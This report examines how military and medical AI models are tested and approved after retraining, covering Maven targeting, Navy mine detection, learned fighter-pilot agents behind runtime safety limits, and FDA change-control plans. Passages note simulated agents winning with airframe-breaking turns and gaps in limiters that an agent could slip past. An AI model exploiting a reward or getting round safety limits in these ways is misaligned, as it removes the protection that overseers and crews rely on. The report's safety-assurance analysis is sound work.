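Maven's first staff had no experience of testing AI. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), they relied on the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, military research laboratories and companies that had fielded models before. Suppliers sent their own test results, but Maven also tested every model on data withheld from the suppliers. It then tested the model with the rest of the software in a laboratory and on live flights.

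The testers used several measures. Precision is the share of marked objects that really are what the software calls them, and recall is the share of real objects that it marks. The F-score combines the two:

F-score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These scores depend on how the analyst uses the software. Floyd said that some users might want to see only objects of which the model was at least 80 per cent confident, while others might go down to 20 per cent to catch things they would otherwise miss. The table gives invented results for one model and a video with 100 vehicles in it:

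| Confidence required | Objects marked | Vehicles among them | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 57 | 95% | 57% | 0.71 |
| 20% | 300 | 90 | 30% | 90% | 0.45 |

The first setting has the higher F-score, but an analyst looking for civilians near a target would have good reason to prefer the second. Testers who compare two versions must therefore use the same setting for both, ideally the one the crews will choose.

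The Pentagon had set no formal performance requirements for the models. According to the National Academies, acceptance of each version, including updates, depended mainly on the Maven team and its users agreeing that the model had performed adequately in operational conditions. Without stated requirements, this was not certification in the strict sense, however careful the tests were.

Maven based the amount of testing for each update on the breadth and depth of the changes, and later versions usually got shorter tests than the first few. One developer working on Maven cut the time for evaluating a supplier's model from months to hours. These quick tests measured the model's accuracy in isolation, so they could not show how an analyst would respond to its mistakes.

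### The update that Maven held back

An episode in 2019 and 2020 is the best evidence that such tests can work. Each earlier update of a fielded recognition model had improved every measure, but a new version did worse than the one it was meant to replace. The testers tried more data and got the same result. Users needed the update immediately, but the team waited for an explanation rather than release it on the assumption that something was wrong with the tests.

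The tests were right. The supplier had lost several key data scientists within a few months, and their replacements knew the model less well and had not tested the new version enough. The developers improved and retrained the model, the testers examined it again, and Maven fielded it.

This case also shows the risk of approving a training pipeline instead of each model. An official who had examined this supplier a year earlier would have seen a pipeline with a perfect record of improvement. The people who made the pipeline work then resigned, while the contract and the product stayed the same. Tests on withheld pictures caught the problem without anyone having to know about the resignations.

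The account comes partly from inside the programme, because Shanahan sat on the National Academies committee. It includes no figures for how much performance fell, how long the delay lasted or how much it hindered users. It also does not cover updates that passed the tests and later proved worse in the field.

Maven's testers were separate from the suppliers but worked for the programme. Yevgeniya Pinelis, who came to lead them, had advised the Pentagon's test office from an outside institute and joined Maven from the Johns Hopkins laboratory. That gave the team some distance from the developers, but not the test office's right to report to Congress.

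### Exercises every 90 days

The recognition models later became part of the Maven Smart System, a digital map of the battlefield on which staff can find a target, assign a weapon to it and record the result. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the system's main software supplier. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version in 90-day cycles, each tied to a military exercise. The exercises began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. A contractor, MORSE Corporation, supplied continuous testing.

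These exercises are much closer to an operational test than a score on stored pictures. Ordinary soldiers used the software for its real purpose about four times a year, far more often than most weapons are tried this way. But the corps that ran the exercises also wanted the system, and its commander judged progress mainly by how efficiently the staff handled targets. Probasco reports that about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. This is an impressive gain in productivity, but it does not show how often the recognition models were right.

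Soldiers provided much of the monitoring between exercises. When the weather changed, they noticed that one model had become less accurate and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched models off when accuracy dropped, which is the simplest way to stop a bad version and needs no one's approval. As with the "Train AI" button, though, switching a model off works only for errors that the operators can see.

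The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 2022 that Maven had managed its contracts successfully but should document its processes more thoroughly. Without thorough documentation, an outside tester would have trouble learning why the team had accepted a particular version.

An official from the test office went further, telling a National Academies committee that there should be an operational test before any substantive update to a system that can kill or lead directly to killing. The committee agreed, and added that a simulation could serve for some of these tests. A 90-day exercise might meet that standard, but it would take too long for a model that developers retrain overnight.

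### From brown earth to jungle and snow

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist, collected many of the known performance figures in a book on Maven. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book, reports that early models mistook clouds over Somalia for flying school buses and, in Afghanistan, trees for people and rocks for buildings. The models improved, but their success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people appeared against thick jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

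A fall of that size is plausible, since the classifiers D'Amour and colleagues tested lost even more accuracy on objects in unusual settings. But the review does not define "success", so 70 per cent could refer to precision, recall or something else. Nor does it give the number of pictures the figures cover. It is also unclear how much the lower figure improved with retraining on pictures from the Philippines.

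Floyd had expected this problem in 2018 and wanted analysts to choose a model suited to their region. Regional models each have an easier task, but there are more versions to test, and a test set from Afghanistan is of little use for testing a model meant for the Philippines. By 2021–22 Maven had more than 1,500 models and selected about two dozen of them for Ukraine.

Even these models were poorly prepared for the Russian invasion in February 2022. They had trouble with snow, and later with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that the Americans collected more satellite images and pressed companies such as Microsoft to retrain the models overnight. The developers used pictures of the long Russian column trying to reach Kyiv. The models began to find vehicles, and American staff passed the locations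 to Ukraine, whose forces sometimes acted on them within seconds.

On one day that year, Maven found more than 260 potential targets. It is unclear how the team tested the overnight versions, or whether any did worse than the version before. The withheld pictures could not have helped much unless testers had already updated them to include snow and Russian tanks.

The models still made many mistakes long after that. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven produced ten false detections for every square kilometre it examined in Ukraine. If each square kilometre also contained one real target and Maven always found it, only one detection in 11, or about 9 per cent, would be correct. An analyst could still save time by checking those 11 places instead of the whole area, but a weapon that fired at all of them would be useless and very dangerous.

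The Pentagon has tried to move Maven's models closer to weapons. Manson said developers took models that had searched satellite images for things such as tanks and adapted them to run on drones and recognise Chinese warships. The models sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but the effort partly failed because the models were difficult to install on different drones and the developers never delivered them on time. On a drone that chooses its own targets, a model would come under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and no analyst would be there to reject false detections such as palm trees.

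Maven's staff also had trouble getting pictures taken at sea. When they wanted to train a model to find submarines, they learned that the hard drives on the Navy's submarine-hunting aircraft were erased after every mission. The Navy resisted at first but eventually supplied the data.

### Maven in the Iran war

Every US combatant command now uses the Maven Smart System, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Its largest test so far was the war with Iran that began in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the system combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of enemy positions, and that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

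Recognition models did only part of this work. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists computer vision as one of six basic functions; others include managing targets and generative AI. Manson told Bateman that the language models sped up the steps that lead to a decision and did not find targets in images. Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) says that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This is compatible with Manson's account if Claude drew up lists from detections and reports that came from elsewhere.

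Kane and Chaudhry contrast language models, which companies replace often, with the Pentagon's older and narrower AI, which they say stays fixed. Maven is an exception, since its staff retrained a narrow recognition model six times within days of first fielding it.

The published figures for the war mostly measure activity. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Pentagon users consumed 20 billion tokens (small pieces of text that a language model reads or writes) a day. Neither this figure nor the number of strikes shows how many of Maven's detections were correct. It is also unclear whether developers retrained the recognition models during the war, so outsiders cannot tell whether updates improved or worsened targeting.

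A thousand strikes in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Staff had longer than that for each target because many worked at once and had chosen some targets beforehand, but Manson said the ability to verify and cross-check was eroding as the process sped up, according to GZERO Media (2026). If analysts have less time to examine each detection, a new model version that makes more false detections is more likely to do harm before anyone notices.

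Critics have blamed reliance on AI for errors in the war. The most serious case is a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that US officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. It also reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Outdated intelligence can mislead targeting staff even if every recognition model works as intended, so these accounts are no reason to attribute the strike to a model update.

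### Finding mines on a changing seabed

The Navy's problem is harder to see, in both senses. An unmanned underwater vehicle sends out pulses of sound and builds a picture of the seabed from the echoes. An object that stands up from the bottom returns a strong echo and casts a shadow where little sound arrives. On a flat seabed, the shadow reveals the object's height:

height = shadow length × sonar's height above the bottom / distance to the far end of the shadow

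If the sonar is ten metres above the bottom and a 2.5-metre shadow ends 50 metres away, the object is 2.5 × 10 / 50 = 0.5 metres high. A rock of that height would cast an equally long shadow, so a recognition model also has to learn to distinguish mines from rocks by shape and texture.

Those differences depend on the place. The seabed off Hawaii does not resemble that of the Red Sea, as Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the Pentagon buy commercial technology, pointed out in a statement quoted by Latent AI. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals, adds that marine life clutters images in coastal waters and makes existing software less accurate. Because the call was written for engineers who might fix the problem, its description of current software is unlikely to be flattering.

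The Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit started AMMO in 2022 because the existing models were inaccurate and slow to adapt, according to Verdict (2024). They chose five companies to build one pipeline for tracking, changing and redeploying models. ExecutiveBiz names them as Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases, and reports that their tools moved from prototype to production in 2024. The companies do not all expand the acronym AMMO the same way.

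### From six months to six days

The Navy used the new pipeline at an exercise in the fall of 2023. In one update there, according to a statement quoted by Domino Data Lab, the vehicles collected sensor data, developers trained new models for a wider range of threats, and the pipeline returned the updated models to the operators.

Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the time for an update fell by 97 per cent, from six months to a few days. Domino gives two figures in *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*: retraining fell from 12 months to six days, and deployment to the vehicles from six months to six days. Six months is about 182 days, so the second claim amounts to

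1 − 6/182 ≈ 97 per cent

and probably describes the same saving as the trade press. The first would be a reduction of more than 98 per cent. If retraining and deployment follow one another, a complete update now takes 12 days, and if they overlap it takes less. All these figures come from the organisations that built or bought the pipeline.

None of them shows how much of the original six months was spent on testing. If testing took a month, a six-day update cannot include the same tests unless the Navy has automated them or runs them at another time. Domino says the programme still met strict accreditation requirements, but in military software these often concern security, and a secure model can still fail to detect mines.

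Labelling is probably the hardest step to speed up. A Maven analyst can usually recognise a palm tree in a video, but a person looking at a blurred sonar echo may not know whether it came from a mine. A diver or a vehicle with a camera may have to go back to check. If labellers guess, the developers will train the new model on those guesses, and testers who use the same labels will mark the model correct for repeating them.

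*U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%*, from the supplier Fiddler AI, says the Navy had found it difficult to monitor and improve its models after deployment. According to *U.S. Navy reduces ML model update time by 97% with Fiddler*, the company added monitoring, visual debugging and tools that help people see why a model gave an answer (explainability). Such a tool might show that a model was reacting to ripples in the sand instead of to the object lying on them. A developer could then stop the release and retrain the model.

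It is unclear which tests a new model had to pass before the Navy loaded it onto a vehicle, what detection rate it had to reach, or whether anyone outside the programme could refuse it. It is also unclear whether operators review all the sonar images or only the objects the model marks. Checking only the marked objects would let them reject false alarms, but they would not see any mines the model missed. They could catch those by reviewing every image, but then the model would save them little work.

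An exercise could supply some of the missing evidence, because its organisers can lay dummy mines and record their positions. Testers could run the old and new models on the same sonar recordings and count the dummies each model misses. Thirty dummies would be enough to expose a very bad update. But even if the new model found all 30, the result would rule out only miss rates above about 10 per cent, and only on similar seabeds.

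## The X-62A, a learned pilot changed between flights

In 2022 and 2023 an American programme flew learned models on a fighter, the X-62A, and changed them between flights, sometimes within hours. An analyst using Maven can reject a palm tree that the model has marked as a person, but nobody checks each command from a model flying an aircraft before it takes effect, and a bad version could cause a crash within seconds. The programme could do this because the aircraft also had separate safety limits that stayed the same and a human pilot who could take over.

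DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019. The programme used the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The Air Force Test Pilot School flies it from Edwards Air Force Base in California.

### Learning to dogfight in a simulator

ACE's engineers call the learned pilots agents. Four developers supplied them for the first flights, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The agents learned largely by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that the Pentagon's AI test manual does not cover. At each step, a simulator gives the agent the state of the fight, the agent chooses a command, and the simulator returns a numerical reward. The training program then adjusts the agent's weights to make commands that led to high rewards more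 likely.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents practised in "billions" of simulations. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, told the magazine that the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation. But the early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so the agents may have won some of those fights with turns that would have broken a real F-16. The team added structural limits before the flights.

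According to *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the developers, an agent had to make a kill in more than 90 per cent of the fights it began on the offensive and be killed in fewer than 10 per cent of those it began on the defensive before it could fly. It also had to fly smoothly and shoot accurately. Engineers then tested it with real aircraft hardware before it flew under supervision.

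### Twenty-one flights

The first agents flew in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which had a related programme for longer-range combat, counts 12 flights that month across the two programmes. Engineers switched between the programmes' agents in minutes on board the aircraft. The laboratory's team could update an agent with data from one flight and fly the new version within hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that crews loaded agents from laptops beside the aircraft and sometimes loaded them after takeoff.

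*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that ACE made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and that its team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That averages about 4,800 lines per flight, but the line count is a poor measure of retraining, which can replace every weight in a model without altering any code. In The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024), Shield AI said that in a single four-week period the team changed more than 30,000 lines of code and up to 8 million weights in each agent.

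In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The crews began with defensive manoeuvres, then flew offensive ones, and then flew nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights. Hefron would not say who won, citing classification, so the public evidence is much better on the agents' safety than on their skill.

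DARPA reported no major problems in the first flights, although the results differed somewhat from the simulations. Pilots noticed that Shield AI's agent was too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance, and the engineers built it into the training. Shield AI says precision and safety improved immediately, but it doesn't say whether the retrained agent became worse at anything else.

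This is a good argument for quick updates, because the fault became apparent only in flight. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that until you fly, "it's all guesswork" (Los Angeles Times, *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader for a historic ride*, 2024).

### What stayed the same

The X-62A has a system of "safety trips" that the Air Force first proved in the late 1990s. The school left it unchanged in 2022, when the aircraft received new computers for machine learning, according to The Air Current. It was one of three safeguards around the agents:

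| Safeguard | What it checked | What happened when a limit was reached |
|---|---|---|
| Safety trips | More than 200 limits that keep the aircraft within a safe range of flight | The system disengaged the agent, stabilised the aircraft and gave control to the safety pilot |
| Flight rules | An altitude of at least 10,000 feet and a distance of at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft | The crews broke off the engagement |
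| Safety pilot | Anything that looked wrong | The pilot could switch the agent off |

The trips act early. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) explain that they leave room to recover by confining experiments to a smaller range of speeds and manoeuvres than an F-16 can safely fly. Even so, Gray told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially". He rated every test "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary flying in an F-16.

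The developers also trained the agents to obey the flight rules and to fire only when the line of fire was clear. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes the Pentagon saying that the team did this "in advance of formal verification methods", meaning that it had tested whether the agents obeyed but had no mathematical proof that they would. An official in a DARPA video said that the agents broke no training rules during the campaign.

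Hobbs and colleagues and The Air Current both describe the safety trips as a separate system from the agents, and the trips are more than 20 years older. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, which relies mainly on that video, describes them as part of the agents, which would mean that retraining could alter the limits. Most likely, the agents learned to stay within limits and the trips were there in case they didn't. These accounts don't report how often a trip disengaged an agent, a figure that would show how much the aircraft's safety depended on the trips.

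### Certifying the limits instead of the model

Colonel James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, said in the same video that there was no civil or military route to certify learned agents for flight-critical systems. The X-62A suggests that officials could certify the limits and the recovery once, and developers could then change the model behind them as often as they liked. Engineers call such a runtime limit "run time assurance", which Hobbs and colleagues describe as completely independent of the main controller.

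Evidence about a limit can remain valid after retraining if it covers every command any model could send. Suppose testers have shown that the aircraft recovers above 10,000 feet even if the agent dives as steeply as the controls allow. A new agent cannot dive more steeply than that, so the old result still applies.

The limit also has to act in time. An aircraft that flies straight at the edge of its permitted area needs room to turn away:

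turning radius = speed² / (9.81 × tangent of the bank angle)

An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second and banked at 60 degrees has a turn radius of about 2,350 metres. A mechanism that triggers only one kilometre from the edge will therefore turn the aircraft too late, even if it works reliably.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a limiter that looks ahead. It calculates the path that the aircraft would follow if it began a turn to safety now, and finds the smallest margin to any limit along that path. It then mixes the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

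command = (1 − share) × pilot's command + share × safe command

share = e^(−sensitivity × margin)

With a sensitivity of 0.01 per metre, for example, the safe command's share is less than 1 per cent at a margin of 500 metres, 37 per cent at 100 metres and 100 per cent at zero. The pilot can keep flying close to a limit, whereas an older safety trip would end the manoeuvre. The researchers consider such trips too restrictive for some tasks.

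The school tested this limiter on the X-62A in September 2024. In 14 tests over five flights, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force (acceleration as a multiple of gravity). The researchers report success in every test, although the g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. In their simplified model of the aircraft, which leaves out wind, capping the command guarantees that the g-force stays within its limits. The real aircraft responded slightly more slowly than the model and overshot. An official who relied on that guarantee would therefore have to set the limit slightly inside the true one.

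No learned agent flew the aircraft in those tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports a simulation in which a learned controller flew a model of the X-62A behind a related limiter. The researchers had to tune the limiter to prevent violations.

### Gaps in the limits of an uncrewed jet

Testers found more serious gaps in the safeguards of the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet that learned agents first flew in July 2023. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the test team's hazard analysis before the flight. The team assumed that the agent "could do anything at any time", which is the right assumption for a model that developers will keep changing.

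The aircraft had a limiter that capped each of the agent's commands separately, so it could not stop a dangerous combination of commands that were each allowed. It also kept no record of earlier commands, so an agent could have rocked the aircraft back and forth more and more violently without exceeding the cap. Even if one version of an agent flew safely for years without ever doing this, the next version might do it on its first flight.

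A second mechanism switched the agent off if the aircraft flew too high, too low, too fast or too slow. Engineers could not easily change the mechanism's settings, so testers could try it only by flying to the real limits. The remote pilot could also switch the agent off, but could not directly see what it was doing. The display could show "autonomy mode" even when the agent was not in control. Without a safety pilot on board, such confusion could delay efforts to save the aircraft.

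Bowers and Thomas call the safeguards "effective but imperfect". The design was already fixed, so the testers dealt with some gaps by changing their procedures. They recommend doing this kind of analysis during design.

### What a limit cannot check

A limit needs a quantity that instruments can measure without relying on the model. An altimeter works the same way whichever agent is flying, but no instrument measures whether an aircraft ahead is hostile. A transponder reply can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply does not prove that it is hostile. A limit on identification would need a second recognition system, which would make its own mistakes and need separate certification.

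The ACE flights largely avoided this problem because the opponents were known and the weapons simulated. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries. The aircraft has since begun to use such sensors. In April 2026, agents used live infrared data to steer it towards an airborne target, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. DefenseScoop reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. Reaching a target the testers have chosen is still easier than deciding which aircraft to attack. According to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026), a planned radar is expected to show whether agents can tell potential threats apart. Flight limits can protect the aircraft, but they will provide no evidence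 on that question.

The limits also do not measure skill. An agent that flies straight and level at 20,000 feet will stay within all of them but will soon be shot down, so testers must still check how well each new version fights.

For recognition models, the nearest equivalent to a limit is a monitor that checks for unfamiliar images. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes one designed for the US Navy, which hopes to track activity on carrier decks with models that keep learning in use. The system compares incoming images with the training images and retrains its classifiers when it rates them as less trustworthy. It keeps a reserve set of weights and replaces it only if the new weights meet set standards. The Navy can also require a person's approval.

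The researchers tested the system on pictures of rotated digits. A classifier trained on digits turned by up to 10 degrees labelled every digit correctly at 10 to 20 degrees but only 22 per cent at 90 to 120 degrees. Retraining during use helped when the pictures changed slowly but made little difference when they changed quickly, which is when an army would need it most. The system has no labels for live pictures, so it relies on measures such as the classifiers' confidence. A good decoy could therefore look familiar and receive a confident wrong label. The researchers left the part of the system meant for certification to later experiments.

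### Exchangeable pilots

The Air Force wants more than 1,000 uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside its crewed fighters. If the autonomy software is separate from the aircraft, the service can replace one company's agent with another's. Shield AI, which supplies agents and would benefit from this arrangement, told The Aviationist that the separation also lets officials certify the aircraft's airworthiness without certifying the agent, and lets manufacturers upgrade the two on different schedules. The XQ-58A shows the difficulty of this approach. Separate programmes had developed the aircraft and its agents, and several of the gaps were in the connection between the two.

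The X-62A is now used to test such exchanges. In autumn 2025, students at the Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin used it for Have Remy, a project in which agents tried to evade simulated missiles. According to Aerospace America, the team trained dozens of agents in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, to prepare them for differences between the simulator and the real aircraft. At least five of the agents then controlled the aircraft over about six flights. The crew chose an agent on a tablet during flight and took over once it had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded the safety parameters.

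To turn left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose over, which made the crew float in their seats. A manoeuvre that is safe for the aircraft can still surprise a human pilot flying beside it, who has to predict where it will go. The participants concluded that the agents' skills had carried over from simulation to flight. They did not judge the project by the share of missiles evaded, because evasion was impossible in some scenarios.

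In April 2026 the school installed an agent from an outside developer and tested enhanced safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its user. This comes close to keeping the limits fixed while changing the pilot, but Kohler does not report how often the rules took effect or whether the agent ever got past them.

### A simulated test for every release

Simulation could supply some of the evidence that limits cannot. *Optimizing Defense AI with Simulation-Driven CI/CD* (Dorn, Ulloa and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline at the drone manufacturer General Atomics. Each code change triggers automatic tests of the software's separate parts. The pipeline then runs the complete software through a simulated mission, with terrain, sensors and enemy forces, and reports any unexpected behaviour.

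The researchers estimate that this replaces 10 to 15 hours of staff time per release with two to three hours of computing. They made the estimate partly by adding up standard times for keystrokes, mouse movements and decisions. They tried the pipeline only on a rudimentary program that issues basic flight commands. The paper also twice gives the saving as "X%", apparently an unfilled placeholder.

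A saving of that size would make it practical to test every version, but the estimate covers effort, not how many faults the tests find. The researchers acknowledge that their simulations do not capture the full complexity of real conditions, and the F-35's simulator took years to validate. Shield AI's agent had also been through extensive simulation before pilots noticed in flight that it closed in too aggressively.

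## Approving a plan for retraining, as with medical devices

Flight limits and simulated missions provide evidence about a new version, but an official still has to decide whether to approve it. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can make part of this decision in advance. A manufacturer submits a device together with a plan for changing it. If FDA accepts both, the manufacturer may release later versions without asking again, provided it makes and tests them as the plan prescribes. This is stricter than approving a training pipeline, because every new version has to pass its own test.

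FDA normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A manufacturer generally has to apply again to make a significant change. In December 2022 Congress explicitly authorized FDA to accept "predetermined change control plans" instead.

### The three parts of a plan

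FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what the agency wants to see in a plan. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. The guidance is advisory, but a manufacturer must follow its plan once FDA has authorised it.

The first part describes the planned changes. FDA recommends keeping them few in number and making each specific enough to test. The manufacturer gives a reason for each change, estimates how often it will update the device, and states whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA will consider devices that update themselves, though it regards them as more complex and suggests limiting what they may change.

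The second part, the modification protocol, covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer sets the pass mark before it has a new version to test. The developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. FDA also asks how the manufacturer will keep its developers from learning about a test set it reuses.

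Testers compare the new version with both its immediate predecessor and the original device, which guards against a slow decline over many small updates. If the new version misses the pass mark, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable when, for example, a damaged file spoiled the results, but each repeat gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck.

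The third part assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect. The test office wanted a similar check on the combined releases of the Air Force's planning software.

### What still needs a new application

FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under the plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it catches) stays within a set margin of the original's. The manufacturer can send a retrained version that meets both conditions straight to hospitals.

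In a second scenario, the manufacturer notices that a retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. Doctors would welcome this, but the plan contains no method for testing such predictions, so the manufacturer must apply again before it can offer the device for that purpose.

A manufacturer may not use a plan to change what a device is for. By the same logic, a model approved to help analysts search drone video would need a new approval before it could steer a missile, even if its weights hadn't changed. A manufacturer also generally has to apply again to alter the plan itself, or to make a significant change that the plan doesn't list or that uses a method the plan doesn't allow. If it releases such a change anyway, FDA can take legal action, including seizing the devices.

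### A detector with four test groups

An army could write a similar plan for a model that finds vehicles in aerial photographs. The plan could let the developers retrain the model every month on new photographs from the same cameras. A new version would go into service only if it found at least 90 per cent of the vehicles in each of four groups of photographs: open country, towns, snow and infrared. Otherwise, the old version would stay in service.

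The testers keep 500 hidden photographs for each group, with one vehicle in each photograph. They require the model to find 462 of the 500, because a model that really finds only 90 per cent would reach that number by luck less than one time in 20. The results below are invented:

| Group | Found by the old version | Found by the new version | Does the new version pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 480 | 488 | Yes |
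| Towns | 470 | 479 | Yes |
| Snow | 466 | 471 | Yes |
| Infrared | 468 | 455 | No |
| Total | 1,884 | 1,893 | |

The new version finds more vehicles overall, but the army keeps the old one because of the infrared result. In infrared, the new version found 455 of 500 vehicles (91 per cent), which is above the required rate. But a model whose true rate is only 90 per cent would do at least that well about one time in four, so the testers can't be confident that the new version meets the standard.

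Adding groups protects more kinds of cases but also blocks more good versions. A model that really finds 94 per cent of the vehicles in every group would pass all four tests about 78 per cent of the time, but all 20 only about 30 per cent. Testers could reduce this problem by using more photographs. The plan also needs a limit on false alarms, since a model that marks everything as a vehicle would find all 2,000.

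### How manufacturers have used the plans

Few manufacturers of AI devices have adopted the plans so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for 43 (5.4 per cent). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that the researchers call this a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers.

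Use of these plans is growing in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of FDA's records up to April 2026, counts 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Most planned changes are retraining on more data, making the device work with more equipment, or improving the algorithm. The public summaries include no information on continuous monitoring or how far conditions must drift before the manufacturer retrains the model. The full plans may cover both, but doctors and patients cannot see them.

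A published update to Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors recognise a scarring lung disease from chest scans, shows how a plan works in practice. The second version also uses age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version's model when those data are missing. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The first version found 34 of the 83 and the second found 37. Among the 217 patients without the disease, the first version was right about 188 and the second about 191.

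The second version therefore gave six more correct answers, and the two versions disagreed on ten patients. Since each answer is simply yes or no, these figures also give the number of negative flips:

corrected mistakes + new mistakes = 10

corrected mistakes − new mistakes = 6

The update corrected eight mistakes and made two new ones, a much better ratio than in the image-classifier experiments. But it mainly added information to an existing model, so its results are a poor guide to what happens when developers retrain the whole model.

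The plan's conditions were also fairly loose. The tests had to rule out a fall of more than ten percentage points in sensitivity, so a slightly worse version could have passed. The researchers, several of whom work for the manufacturer, checked subgroups only for gross inconsistencies. Some patients were assessed with the first version's model because they had missing data, and only eight of them had the disease. A rule that accuracy must hold in every named subgroup would have required many more patients.

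There is little evidence on whether patients are safer after such updates. MedTech Dive reported on a study of 950 AI devices in which 60 devices had 182 recalls, with about 43 per cent of the recalls occurring within a year of authorisation. These figures cover AI devices in general and do not show how many recalls followed an update. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on oversight of medical AI, points out that FDA's database of harmful events cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because manufacturers do not have to report one. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has told FDA to assess whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices after release.

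The plans are even less tested for generative AI. By June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. In a discussion paper that year, it suggested that manufacturers could rerun benchmarks on modified devices, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026).

### Fixed models in aviation

In its guidance, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has expected developers to finish training a model before they seek approval for it. The agency describes a W-shaped development process. In the traditional V-shaped process, engineers work down from requirements to a finished product, then back up through tests of larger and larger parts. The W adds a middle stage, in which developers train the model and verify what it has learned before they build it into the aircraft's system and verify it again. If they retrain the model, they have to repeat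 both checks.

ED-324, the industry standard being written by a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, also focuses at first on models that learn from labelled examples before entering service. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft due by the end of December.

EASA's rules are unfinished too. In 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and invited comments. It planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In a 2026 account of its approach, EASA lists configuration control and performance monitoring among the evidence it expects.

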